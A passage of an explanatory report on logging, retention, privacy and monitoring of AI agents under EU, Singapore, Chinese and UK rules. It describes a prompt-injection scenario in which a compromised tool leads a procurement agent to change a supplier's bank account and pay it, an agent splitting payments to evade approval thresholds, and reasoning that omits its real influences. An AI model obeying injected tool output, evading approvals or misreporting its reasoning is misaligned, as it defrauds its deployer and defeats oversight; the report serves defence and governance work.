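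Recording everything an agent does takes a lot of storage. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day in 40 steps each, and the log stores 200 kilobytes of context with every step, the log grows by 80 gigabytes a day. Much of that is repeated, because each step usually includes the text of earlier ones. The agencies acknowledge that such logs can be repetitive and hard to interpret, and recommend storage-efficient methods. An organisation could, for example, store each document once and have later entries refer to it.

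Singapore's selective approach is cheaper, but it can miss the start of an attack, because the first step may be a harmless-looking call to a low-risk tool. A sensible compromise would be to keep a short entry for every tool call and save full inputs and outputs for high-risk actions and everything that led up to them.

### China's guidelines and the OpenClaw warnings

China's cyber security standards committee, TC260, issued security guidelines for deploying and using agents on 1 July 2026. It had consulted on them from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* says the guidelines are meant to help individuals and organisations assess, deploy, operate and decommission agents securely, in line with China's laws on cyber security, data and personal information. These are practice guidelines, so the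 binding duties remain in those laws. Unlike the six agencies' guidance, the guidelines treat decommissioning as a separate stage.

More specific advice followed the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) describes it as a personal assistant that people use through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw can also run system commands, open files and control a browser, according to a guide to deploying such agents from the Chinese industry alliance AIIA (2026).

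On 10 March 2026, China's national computer emergency response centre issued an alert about OpenClaw's weak default security settings. The dangers included leaked credentials, accidentally deleted data and malicious plugins, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). On 22 March, the centre and an industry association published guidelines for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that many installations were directly exposed to the public internet.

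The centre's recommendations on OpenClaw include a complete system for auditing operation logs. According to *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026), an attacker who gets into OpenClaw can easily take full control of the system. The attacker could then erase any log stored on the same computer, so a company that uses OpenClaw should send its logs to a separate machine as the agent works.

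### A trace of the procurement attack

The procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows why the choice of log fields matters. In it, an attacker misuses a trusted agent through a compromised tool, and the audit log looks legitimate.

To make this concrete, suppose the tool looks up exchange rates. An employee, buyer 07, asks the agent to compare two quotes for office chairs. A basic log in the payment system might record only that the procurement agent approved a payment of €48,000 at 10:42:07. A trace would link that entry to the three steps before it:

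| Step | Time | From | To | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41:52 | Buyer 07 | Procurement agent | Compare two chair quotes in euros | Task started |
| 2 | 10:41:58 | Procurement agent | Exchange-rate tool | Get the dollar rate | Rate returned, with instructions to update a supplier's account and pay it |
| 3 | 10:42:03 | Procurement agent | Contract database | Change the supplier's bank account | Success |
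| 4 | 10:42:07 | Procurement agent | Payment system | Approve €48,000 | Success |

The sequence already looks wrong, since nobody needs to pay a supplier in order to compare quotes. The detailed fields show an investigator where to look next:

| Field | Recorded value | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Originating user | Buyer 07 | The buyer asked for a comparison and has no authority to approve payments |
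| Delegation chain | Buyer 07 → procurement agent | Nobody from the finance department took part |
| Authorisation | Standing permission from launch; no approver for this payment | The system allowed the payment because of the agent's general access, not because of this task |
| Tool version | Exchange-rate tool 2.4; approved version 2.3 | The tool changed after the organisation reviewed it |
| Result | Step 2 returned payment instructions; step 4 paid a newly changed account | The instructions came from the tool, not from the buyer |

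Most of these clues are weak by themselves, because buyers sometimes start legitimate purchases and tools receive routine updates. An attacker who controls a remote tool can also change its behaviour without changing the version number. The tool's recorded response is the strongest evidence because it shows where the instructions entered.

If the attacker sent requests directly in the agent's name, the trace might have no originating user. A payment system could refuse a request because that field is missing.

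The authorisation field is easy to get wrong, because an entry marked "authorised" may show only that the agent presented a valid credential. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a credential may open a system without establishing which actions its holder may take. *Agentic process evidence* quotes a more useful requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards. When an agent takes a security-critical action on its own initiative, OWASP wants the log to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome of the decision. The procurement trace would lack the approver's name.

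The values must also come from a reliable source. If the agent filled in the originating user itself, a hidden instruction could make it enter the finance director's name. The login system should supply the user, the access-control service should supply the authorisation, and the gateway should record what the tool returned.

### How OpenTelemetry links the steps

The payment system, contract database and exchange-rate tool may each keep a separate log, and tracing connects their entries. IMDA suggests that organisations consider OpenTelemetry, an open standard that engineers already use to follow requests through conventional software.

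When buyer 07 makes the request, the software creates a trace ID, a long random number that identifies the whole task. It records each operation as a "span", which has its own ID, a start and end time and the ID of the operation that triggered it. When the agent calls a tool, it includes the trace ID and its current span ID in the call, so the tool's software can attach its own spans to the same trace. An investigator can later search for the trace ID and rebuild the task as a tree of operations, even if dozens of other tasks were running at the same time.

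The parent IDs also help put entries in order when clocks are out of sync. If the payment system's clock were twenty seconds slow, its entry would appear to come before the buyer's request, but the parent ID would still place it after the request.

OpenTelemetry carries whatever details an organisation chooses to attach, so adopting it does not guarantee a useful audit log. The organisation has to add fields such as the approver and the approved tool version. It should also check the sampling settings, because engineers often keep only a fraction of traces to save money. Sampling is reasonable for finding slow web pages, but an organisation that keeps a random 10% of its traces has a 90% chance of discarding the trace that shows a particular fraudulent payment.

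### How hash chaining exposes tampering

Someone who wants to hide the fraud could edit the log afterwards. Hash chaining makes such changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different code. In a chained log, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

*hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

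H is the hash function. If someone removes the tool's instructions from step 2 of the procurement trace, that step's hash changes and no longer matches the value used to calculate the hash of step 3, so anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch.

A hash chain alone does not protect a log from an attacker who controls all of it. The attacker can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that looks intact. The organisation therefore needs to keep recent hashes somewhere the attacker cannot reach, or have a separate system sign them. Help Net Security recommends signing every action with a key the agent does not hold and storing the receipts where the agent cannot reach them.

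The technique is older than AI agents. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites Schneier and Kelsey's work on secure audit logs, and Crosby and Wallach's on more efficient ways to organise them. Arranging the hashes in a tree instead of a single chain makes checking much faster, because an auditor needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, applies tamper protection to an agent that runs its monthly payroll. As IMDA describes it, the human resources director first authorises the agent to use certain records and sets a ceiling for the bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits, and a cryptographically verifiable ledger records every step, including blocked actions. Recording blocked actions matters because a blocked transfer leaves no trace in the bank account but may be the first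 sign that someone is manipulating the agent.

Tamper evidence protects a record from later changes but does not make the record accurate or complete. In the procurement scenario, nobody altered the basic log, so a hash chain would have preserved its misleading entry.

### Are regulators converging on one kind of audit trail?

The wording of the main regulatory and standards texts supports only part of the claim, made by some AI safety researchers in 2026, that regulators and standards bodies are converging on automatic, tamper-evident audit trails comprehensive enough to reconstruct a system's chain of decisions.

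| Text | Automatic? | Tamper-evident? | Comprehensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Yes, expressly | Not mentioned | Only as far as the three purposes require |
| IMDA's framework | Continuous logging | Nobody should be able to delete records of failures | Depends on the objective; high-risk activities first |
| Six agencies' guidance | Logging by default | Agents cannot write to logs; people review deletions | Yes |
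| Chinese centre's OpenClaw advice | Not specified in its call for log audits | Not specified in its call for log audits | Calls for complete auditing of operation logs |

The texts agree most closely that logging should be a routine part of running an agent, and less on how much to record. None of these provisions expressly requires tamper evidence, which reveals tampering after it has happened. IMDA's rule against deletion and the agencies' rule on write access aim to prevent tampering. An administrator with the right password could still edit a log that agents cannot change, and without something like a hash chain the edit might go unnoticed.

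The claim is weakened further because Article 12, the only binding text in the table, requires less detail than the agencies ask for. Help Net Security argues that a log anyone could alter without detection has no value as evidence, and that signed, chained records would satisfy the aim of Article 12. The article's writer is developing a log-signing product, and the argument goes further than the law. Courts and investigators can give weight to an ordinary log if other records support it, such as a bank statement showing the same payment.

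The claim currently describes good practice better than the law, but it may become true later. The European draft standard has a heading on log protection, and if the final version required tamper evidence, providers would have a strong reason to adopt it.

### Actions outside the log

A log covers only what happens inside the system's monitoring boundary, and outside tools may operate beyond it. In the procurement trace, the gateway can record what the agent sent to the exchange-rate tool and what the tool returned, but not whether the tool also passed the chair quotes to a competitor. The organisation would need the tool supplier's log to find out, which is a good reason to secure access to it in the contract.

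The gaps are worse when several agents are involved. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when a decision is spread across agents, no single log contains all of it. If one agent shortlists suppliers, a second negotiates and a third pays, each log may look reasonable even when the combined result is fraudulent. A shared trace ID solves much of this within one company, but only if every agent passes the ID on. Companies also have little reason to share full traces with each other.

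Company audit systems were not designed for delegation among several agents either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes this point to the US project on agent identity. The paper also notes that organisations handling the same personal data have no common way to combine their evidence. Pooling that evidence in one place would create its own privacy problems.

*Right to History* (2026) argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider who controls the log, whereas someone who runs an agent on a home computer is provider, deployer and overseer at once. This overstates the legal problem, because the Act does not treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The argument is stronger for small businesses. A recruiter who uses OpenClaw on a laptop to rank applicants is using it professionally, and could take on a provider's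 duties by giving the agent a high-risk purpose. The recruiter would then have to ensure that the agent kept adequate logs, but would also be able to erase them.

### Why a complete trace may not reveal the cause

A complete record of an agent's steps doesn't necessarily show which step caused the result. Mahale showed this with a simple simulation of an agent that takes four steps. One step retrieves information, and the last calls a tool. The tool call follows the retrieved information 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The other two steps have no effect on the outcome.

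One way to measure a step's influence is to replace its action with a new random choice, rerun the later steps and see how the outcome changes. In this simulation, the method gave the useless first step the same score as the decisive retrieval on every run, because rerunning the agent from the first step also produces a new retrieval.

Mahale then kept the later steps' random values from the original run. The useless steps now scored zero, as they should. But the retrieval also scored zero in about one run in ten. In those runs the tool call had done the opposite of what the retrieval suggested, so the retrieval's direct effect on the outcome and its effect through the tool call cancelled out.

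Investigators can use this better method only if the log preserved the random values behind the agent's choices, and they would still need to treat a score of zero with caution. The simulation shows that an investigator can identify the wrong step even when the log lists every step correctly. Because the simulation is far simpler than a real agent, it does not show how often these errors occur in practice.

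Which step an investigation should identify also depends on its purpose. Mahale compared the better method with an existing rule that looks for the point at which the outcome became fixed, and the two identified different steps in 52 of 60 runs. The rule selected the final tool call, while the new method usually selected the retrieval. In the procurement case, the corresponding candidates would be the payment approval and the exchange-rate tool's response. A company that wants to stop the next fraudulent payment may start with the approval, while one that wants to find the attacker needs the tool's response.

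### Written reasoning as evidence

An agent's written reasoning often includes reasons for its actions. IMDA recommends logging this reasoning and the agent's plan for users to check, but warns that the text may not faithfully explain the agent's actions.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* gave models questions with hints to the answers and examined cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and current ones may have different rates, but the study shows that a model can write a plausible explanation that omits what influenced its answer.

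The procurement agent might write, "The supplier's account details are out of date, so I will correct them before payment." An investigator who read only that sentence could mistake an attack for a clerical error. The tool's recorded response would show where the agent got the idea to change the details.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In the trial by Google and Singapore's government, it helped testers work out why an agent had included irrelevant personal details in applications for social assistance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest using it more cautiously, to flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. If the procurement agent writes that it is comparing quotes while it changes a bank account, the mismatch is useful evidence even if the explanation is false.

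## Keeping, protecting and sharing the logs

Investigators can use a log only if it still exists and they are allowed to read it. A year after the fraudulent payment in the procurement scenario, the company might still have the payment entry but have deleted the exchange-rate tool's response, which showed where the instructions came from. The AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, while data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need.

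### Minimum periods

Article 19 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires the provider of a high-risk agent to keep the agent's automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months. Help Net Security notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Each duty covers only the logs that the provider or deployer controls, and both start with the other postponed high-risk rules.

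Several companies may each control part of an agent's record. The provider may hold the model's inputs and outputs, the deployer the record of tool calls, and a calendar supplier its own log of bookings. Neither article requires the calendar supplier to keep anything unless it is itself a provider or deployer of a high-risk system.

The anonymous online guide *EU AI Act Article 12 logging recordkeeping deployer obligations* (agentliability-eu.pages.dev) sensibly advises that, before buying an agent, a deployer should secure access to the logs, the right to keep them for the required period and a way to export them when the contract ends. Otherwise the deployer may comply with the Act and still be unable to investigate its own agent. The guide also concludes that a deployer cannot comply if the provider holds the logs and refuses access. This seems too strict, because the deployer has no duty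 to keep logs it does not control.

The Act does not specify when the six months begin. If the period runs separately for each entry, an organisation could delete the first entries from a four-month recruitment task two months after the task ends. If an applicant complained three months after being rejected, the record of the CV screening would be gone. Organisations can avoid this by counting the six months from the end of the task.

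Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law, which can require much longer retention periods. The same guide gives five years for investment firms' records of orders and transactions, although it is unclear whether these records include every step an agent takes before a trade.

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. This duty applies regardless of an AI system's risk level, so it can cover a company whose office agent would fall outside the EU's high-risk category. However, network logs mainly record connections and security events, so a company could keep all of them and still not know what its agent read in a document before making a payment.

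Voluntary guidance generally lets the organisation decide how long to keep logs. The logging advice from IMDA and the six cyber security agencies focuses on what to record and who may delete it. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends strict retention deadlines for each category of data but suggests no figures.

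### How much space six months of logs takes

Suppose an agent handles 2,000 tasks a day in 50 steps each, and the log stores 20 kilobytes for each step:

*2,000 tasks × 50 steps × 20 kilobytes = 2 gigabytes a day*

*2 gigabytes × 183 days = 366 gigabytes*

Many laptops can hold that much, and the total stops growing once the oldest entries expire. Keeping the same logs for five years would take about 3.7 terabytes. The busier agent in the previous section, which produced 80 gigabytes a day, would need almost 15 terabytes for six months of logs.

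Selective logging reduces these totals. If the first agent's log stored full content only for the 5% of steps that involve high-risk actions, and a one-kilobyte entry for every other step, six months of logs would take about 36 gigabytes. But the step that matters may be among the other 95%, as the exchange-rate request was in the procurement attack.

The company could keep everything for 14 days and then discard the content of low-risk steps. This would take about 61 gigabytes of storage, and the tool's response would still be available if the company discovered the fraud within two weeks.

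Lossless compression shrinks the logs without discarding anything. If it reduced the text to a fifth of its size, the full six months would fit into about 73 gigabytes, though software would have to unpack the files before anyone could search them. Summaries written by a language model save more space but are much riskier, because they could omit the one odd sentence that misled the agent or add something that never happened.

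Saving storage is therefore a weak reason to delete logs from an agent of this size, and protecting the personal data in them is a better one.

### The conflict with data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. An organisation must have a specific purpose for using such data, use no more than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. The GDPR covers far more agents than the high-risk rules do. Nannini and colleagues list it among the laws that apply to customer service and accounting agents, because these handle data about customers, employees and suppliers.

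Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a time for a project meeting. The agent searches her mailbox and opens a message in which a colleague asks to leave early because his wife is having surgery. A full trace stores that message as a search result. The colleague's wife has never used the agent and doesn't know the log exists, but it now contains information about her health, which the GDPR protects especially strictly.

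*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a joint note by France's AI and Digital Council (CIANum) and its data protection authority (CNIL), describes how an agent with access to someone's email, calendar and documents may read information it doesn't need for its task, then copy it into memory or send it to an outside service.

Article 19 of the AI Act does not clearly settle the conflict between keeping logs and data protection. It probably gives companies a legal reason to keep logs for six months, after which they need a justification of their own. The six-month minimum applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. This could be read as allowing the GDPR to shorten the period, but that reading is weaker because the GDPR contains general principles and no fixed periods for logs. The minimum also does not determine how much personal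 data should enter the log.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, is writing guidelines with the European Commission on how the two laws fit together. CIANum and CNIL expected the guidelines by the end of 2026.

The best way to reduce the conflict is to limit what the agent reads. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. The second method leaves no data about other guests to log, and the log still holds everything a later investigation would need.

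### What the data protection authorities have said

In the French note, CIANum and CNIL call for both more detailed records and shorter agent memories. For each task, they want users to be able to see which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, what they exchanged and in what order. They recommend that each agent have its own isolated memory, which could be limited in size and expire automatically. Otherwise, someone who deletes a sensitive file from a shared folder may be unable to tell whether an agent still has it in memory.

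An organisation can meet both requests if it separates the memory an agent uses for its work from the log people use to check the agent. The AEPD explicitly makes this distinction. The agent's memory can then expire quickly, while the log shows what the memory contained when the agent made a decision. Old data is then less likely to influence new tasks, but the log still holds a copy of it.

The guidelines from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) cover logs in the most detail. They describe logs as a safeguard, because logs allow audits and deter abuse, but also as a risk if logs turn into "hyper-surveillance" of users, leak, or become training data for models. The AEPD is particularly concerned about components that several processes share. If the same language model handles recruitment, customer complaints and sick leave, its log could collect information about one person from all three.

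In the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026. It warned that organisations might define their purposes for processing personal data too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks, that agents might process more personal data than they need, and that complex systems could make it harder for people to exercise their rights. The report states that it is not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

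On 8 October, the ICO published a 37-page call for evidence that sets out its expectations and asks companies how they meet them. The document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). Rijo's *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026) reports that the requested evidence includes tamper-evident logs and the isolation of sessions from each other.

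*ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". But the detailed rules are still missing. The ICO lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on the contents page of *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November.

Singapore published guidelines on personal data in generative AI in July 2026. Its Personal Data Protection Act requires organisations to stop keeping personal data once it no longer serves its original purpose and they have no legal or business need for it. The allowance for business needs probably gives companies more freedom to keep old logs than the GDPR does.

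None of the French, Spanish or British documents creates new duties for agents. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* calls the French note exploratory and says it announces no further guidance. But the data protection laws behind these documents already bind companies, so an organisation cannot treat its logs as unregulated just because no regulator has yet published rules for agents.

### Ways to protect people, and their cost to an investigation

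This table lists ways an organisation can reduce the personal data in its logs or restrict who sees it. The AEPD recommends versions of the second, third and fifth measures.

| Measure | How it works | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software removes names, health details and similar data before it stores an entry | Proof that the removed text caused the action |
| Pseudonyms | A code replaces each name, and a separate file links codes to people | The person's identity, if the file is unavailable or someone has deleted it |
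| Separate stores | A shared model records only where a request came from and its type, while each process keeps its own content | A second copy of the content, and time spent matching entries |
| Tiered access | Most staff see only basic details and need approval to open the content | Time, which matters most during an attack |
| Different periods | The organisation deletes content early but keeps times, tools and results for longer | The reasons for older actions |

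Redaction is the hardest of these to reverse. An applicant might sue because a recruitment agent ranked her lower after reading her name. If the software replaced every name with "[removed]" before storing the CVs, nobody can tell from the log which names the agent saw. Redaction software also makes mistakes, such as missing a rare surname or removing an account number that an investigator needs to trace a payment. Pseudonyms preserve more evidence, but the data remains personal under the GDPR because the organisation can still link it to people.

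For many agents, a good default is to keep a short entry for each step longer than the record of what the agent read. One-kilobyte entries for every step of the 2,000-task agent would take only about 110 gigabytes over three years. An investigator could still establish which agent made a payment two years earlier, on whose authority and with which tool, but not what the agent had read beforehand. The short entries may also identify employees, so the organisation needs a reason to keep them.

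Any automatic deletion needs an exception for disputes. When someone complains or discovers a suspicious payment, the organisation should immediately suspend deletion of the related traces. The GDPR allows organisations to keep data they need to bring or defend legal claims, but this only helps if the content has not already been deleted.

Deletion also conflicts with hash chaining, the technique that makes changes to a log visible, because removing an entry breaks the chain. An organisation can avoid this by storing the content separately and including only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the content without affecting the later hashes, and an auditor can still confirm that nobody has altered the rest of the chain. However, someone could guess a short text, such as a name, by hashing likely candidates. To prevent this, the software should add a secret random value to the text before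 hashing it and delete that value with the content.

### Who may see the logs

Deployers need the logs to supervise an agent, but a provider with many customers cannot hand over its whole log, since it contains other customers' data. The provider should separate customers' records from the start, because extracting one customer's entries from a mixed log after a failure would be slow and could expose another customer's data.

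Under Article 21 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk agent must give a competent authority access to the logs under its control when the authority makes a reasoned request. The authority must treat them as confidential. Deployers have a separate duty to cooperate with authorities. Data protection authorities have their own powers under the GDPR, which also cover agents outside the high-risk category. But if a case opens eight months after a decision, the company may have kept its logs for the required six months and then lawfully deleted them.

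Outside auditors have no general right under the Act to see a company's logs, so their access usually depends on a contract. The GDPR requires organisations to secure audit rights from suppliers that process personal data on their behalf. An auditor who only needs to check that traces are complete can usually work with pseudonyms, and could request the real names for a small sample.

People affected by an agent's actions can request the personal data a log holds about them, but not the whole log. The AEPD wants organisations to design agents and logs so that they can answer such requests. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* adds that outside suppliers may also hold relevant logs, and that prompts can be personal data. In the meeting example, the colleague's wife could request the information about her surgery, but she would have to know or guess that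 the company had it, and the company would have to find it among millions of log entries.

Companies can refuse some access requests. On 19 March 2026, in the *Brillen Rottler* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation may invoke abusive intent when someone uses the right of access for something other than its purpose, according to Lexing's *Lettre JTDIA 003 mai 2026* (2026). Under the GDPR, the organisation has to prove that a request is excessive. An applicant who wants to know why an agent rejected her is using the right for an ordinary purpose, even if the answer may help her sue.

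### Employees in the logs

An agent's log also contains information about the people who work with the agent. It can show what a recruiter asked, when she started work, how often she corrected the agent and how long she took to approve each rejection. Some of this information is needed to check human oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect people and rest solely on automated processing. CIANum and CNIL interpret the Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scoring to mean that human involvement must be real and able to influence the result. If a log shows that a recruiter approved 60 rejections in two minutes, her approval was probably a formality.

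The same entries would let her manager rank recruiters by speed, a different purpose that would need its own justification. Ranking could also make oversight worse, because recruiters who know they are being timed have a reason to approve the agent's suggestions without reading them. The AEPD recommends recording only what traceability and security require, replacing employees' names with pseudonyms and setting expiry dates. An employer could show line managers only team totals and allow investigators to identify an individual when they have a specific reason.

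Employees' privacy can also limit what an affected person learns. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that people can find out when and why an organisation consulted their data, but are not generally entitled to the names of employees who did so on the employer's instructions, unless they need the names to exercise their rights. An applicant could therefore learn that someone opened her file at 10:42 to review a ranking, but perhaps not who it was. The employer still needs to be able to identify the recruiter, because internal investigators may have to ask what the recruiter saw before approving the rejection.

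## Monitoring agents and controlling changes after deployment

A log prevents harm only if a person or program examines it in time to act. After deployment, this work consists of three activities that need different evidence and run at different speeds.

| Activity | Question | Timescale | Example for a recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Should this action go ahead? | Seconds or minutes | Software blocks the agent when it tries to open salary records |
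| Performance review | Does the agent still do its job well? | Weeks or months | Staff compare rejection rates for different groups of applicants |
| Reassessment after a change | Does the original risk assessment still hold? | Whenever the model, tools or purpose change | The provider repeats its tests before switching to a new model |

None of these can replace the others. A live monitor could pass 10,000 rankings that each look plausible without detecting that the agent has begun to favour graduates of one university. A quarterly review would probably find that pattern, but it would come too late to stop a fraudulent payment.

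According to *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026), many serious failures of financial agents are failures of process, such as a skipped approval or an unsafe tool call, and they emerge only while the agent is running. A bank that checks only final results can miss them, because a payment may reach the right supplier even though the agent never asked for the required approval.

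### Monitoring duties under the EU Act

The AI Act divides monitoring of high-risk agents between the provider, the deployer and the people who oversee the agent. In practice, these duties will take effect when the other postponed high-risk rules do.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that people can effectively oversee it during use. The oversight measures must suit the agent's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to:

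- understand what the agent can and cannot do, and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the agent's output correctly
- decide not to use the agent, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

The deployer must then assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

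Some of these abilities are harder to provide for an agent than for software that only gives advice. A recruiter can disregard a ranking, but cannot recall a rejection email that an applicant has already read. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also be unsafe. If someone cuts its power after it has cancelled an applicant's interview but before it has booked the replacement, the applicant is left without an interview. The provider would have to design the stop procedure to complete or undo the unfinished step, or at least to tell someone about it.

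Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning may lead an agent to evade oversight. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. If requests for approval slow a task down, training could reward ways of avoiding them. For example, an agent that needs approval for payments above €1,000 might learn to split a €5,000 payment into six smaller ones. Applying the limit to the daily total instead of to each payment would catch this.

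Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the agent's operation according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. If a deployer has reason to believe that the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. A council that has such concerns about its recruitment agent therefore can't keep it running while waiting for the provider to reply.

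Under Article 72, the provider must set up a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the agent's risks. The system must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can tell whether the agent still complies. The provider cannot just wait for complaints, but it does not have to watch each customer's agent live. Much of the data it needs, such as which shortlisted applicants the council hired, belongs to deployers, so contracts should settle what deployers will share and how they will protect applicants' data.

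Where relevant, the provider must also analyse the agent's interaction with other AI systems. For example, if applicants start using their own agents to tailor CVs to each vacancy, the recruitment agent might give nearly everyone a high score, although nobody has altered it. The provider could detect this from the distribution of scores across its customers, but would find it much harder to identify the outside agents responsible because it has no right to inspect them.

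The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a template for this plan by 2 February 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act to replace the template with guidance, which would give providers more freedom over the plan's form. A provider should not wait for an official model before writing its plan, because the duty to have a plan applies without one. The harmonised standard on quality management is probably a better starting point, because that area of the standards work includes post-market monitoring.

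### Alerts and responses in Singapore's framework

The Act leaves open how to notice that an agent is misbehaving. IMDA suggests three methods, each with its own weakness.

| Method | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | An alert when the agent attempts unauthorised access or repeats a tool call too often within a set time | Harm that stays just below the threshold |
| Anomaly detection | Software learns the agent's usual behaviour and flags departures from it | Slow changes that the software comes to treat as normal |
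| Agents that monitor other agents | A second agent reads the first one's actions as they happen and flags inconsistencies | Errors that both agents make, or instructions that manipulate both |

Fixed thresholds are the easiest to explain and test, so they suit actions that an agent should never take. Anomaly detection can find problems that no rule covers, but it needs a period of normal behaviour to learn from, which a new agent lacks.

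A monitoring agent can judge things that are hard to write as rules. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, uses a related technique in TracyAI, which answers security questionnaires. A language model checks whether each draft answers the question and whether the evidence supports it, while a separate program scores qualities such as relevance. If a draft does not pass both checks within three attempts, the software stops the task. IMDA reports that TracyAI cut a job at a Hong Kong financial institution from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but does not say how many wrong answers the checks caught.

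An organisation could make a monitoring agent less likely to repeat the errors of the agent it checks by using a model from a different developer as the monitor, and by showing it the record of tool calls as well as the checked agent's explanation. The two agents should not share a memory, because one planted falsehood could then mislead both.

The organisation also needs to decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. IMDA suggests leaving low-priority alerts for a scheduled review, but high-priority ones may require pausing the agent until a person has assessed them. If the agent malfunctions catastrophically or is compromised, the organisation should consider shutting it down and switching to a fallback. A council's fallback might be to have recruiters read applications themselves, which requires enough recruiters who still know how to do it.

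Alerts can also override earlier permissions. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy lets engineers permanently approve a type of command, such as one that downloads documentation. If a later command matches that type but also writes an unexpected file, the monitoring software can require new approval.

IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when the approval system fails, for example because the supervisor is unreachable. This is sensible for payments but could be dangerous for an agent that controls a building's ventilation, where doing nothing may also cause harm. The organisation should therefore decide the default for each kind of action.

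### Why most alerts may be false

Even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

*harmful calls flagged = 10 × 0.90 = 9*

*harmless calls flagged = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000*

*share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%*

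Reviewers would receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which only about nine (one in 112) would be real. The monitor would miss the tenth harmful call, so no reviewer would see it. At two minutes per alert, the reviews would take almost 34 hours of work a day. A reviewer who approved every flagged call without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time but would let through every harmful call that the monitor had caught.

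Automatically blocking every flagged call would stop an agent too often for it to be of much use. If a typical task takes 40 calls, and each harmless call has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about a third of harmless tasks would be blocked at least once.

The table compares the original monitor with some ways to reduce the burden. The figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Alerts a day | Harmful calls flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
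|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Monitor that wrongly flags only 0.1% | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| Original monitor on 5,000 high-risk calls, which include 8 of the harmful ones | 57 | 7 | 13% |
| Original monitor plus a second check that keeps 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 58 | 8 | 14% |

Focusing monitoring on high-risk calls cuts the work by about 94%, which supports IMDA's advice to prioritise high-risk activities, but it leaves two harmful calls unmonitored. The second check misses fewer harmful calls, but the calculation assumes that it does not repeat the first monitor's mistakes. That assumption may be badly wrong if both use the same model.

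Organisations should reserve human review for a few alerts about serious actions, and let software handle the rest through limits, delays and automatic reversal. They also need to measure the false-alarm rate in live use, because a vendor's claim that its monitor is "99% accurate" is almost no help in predicting how many alerts staff will have to read, or how many of those will matter.

### Checking the human approvers

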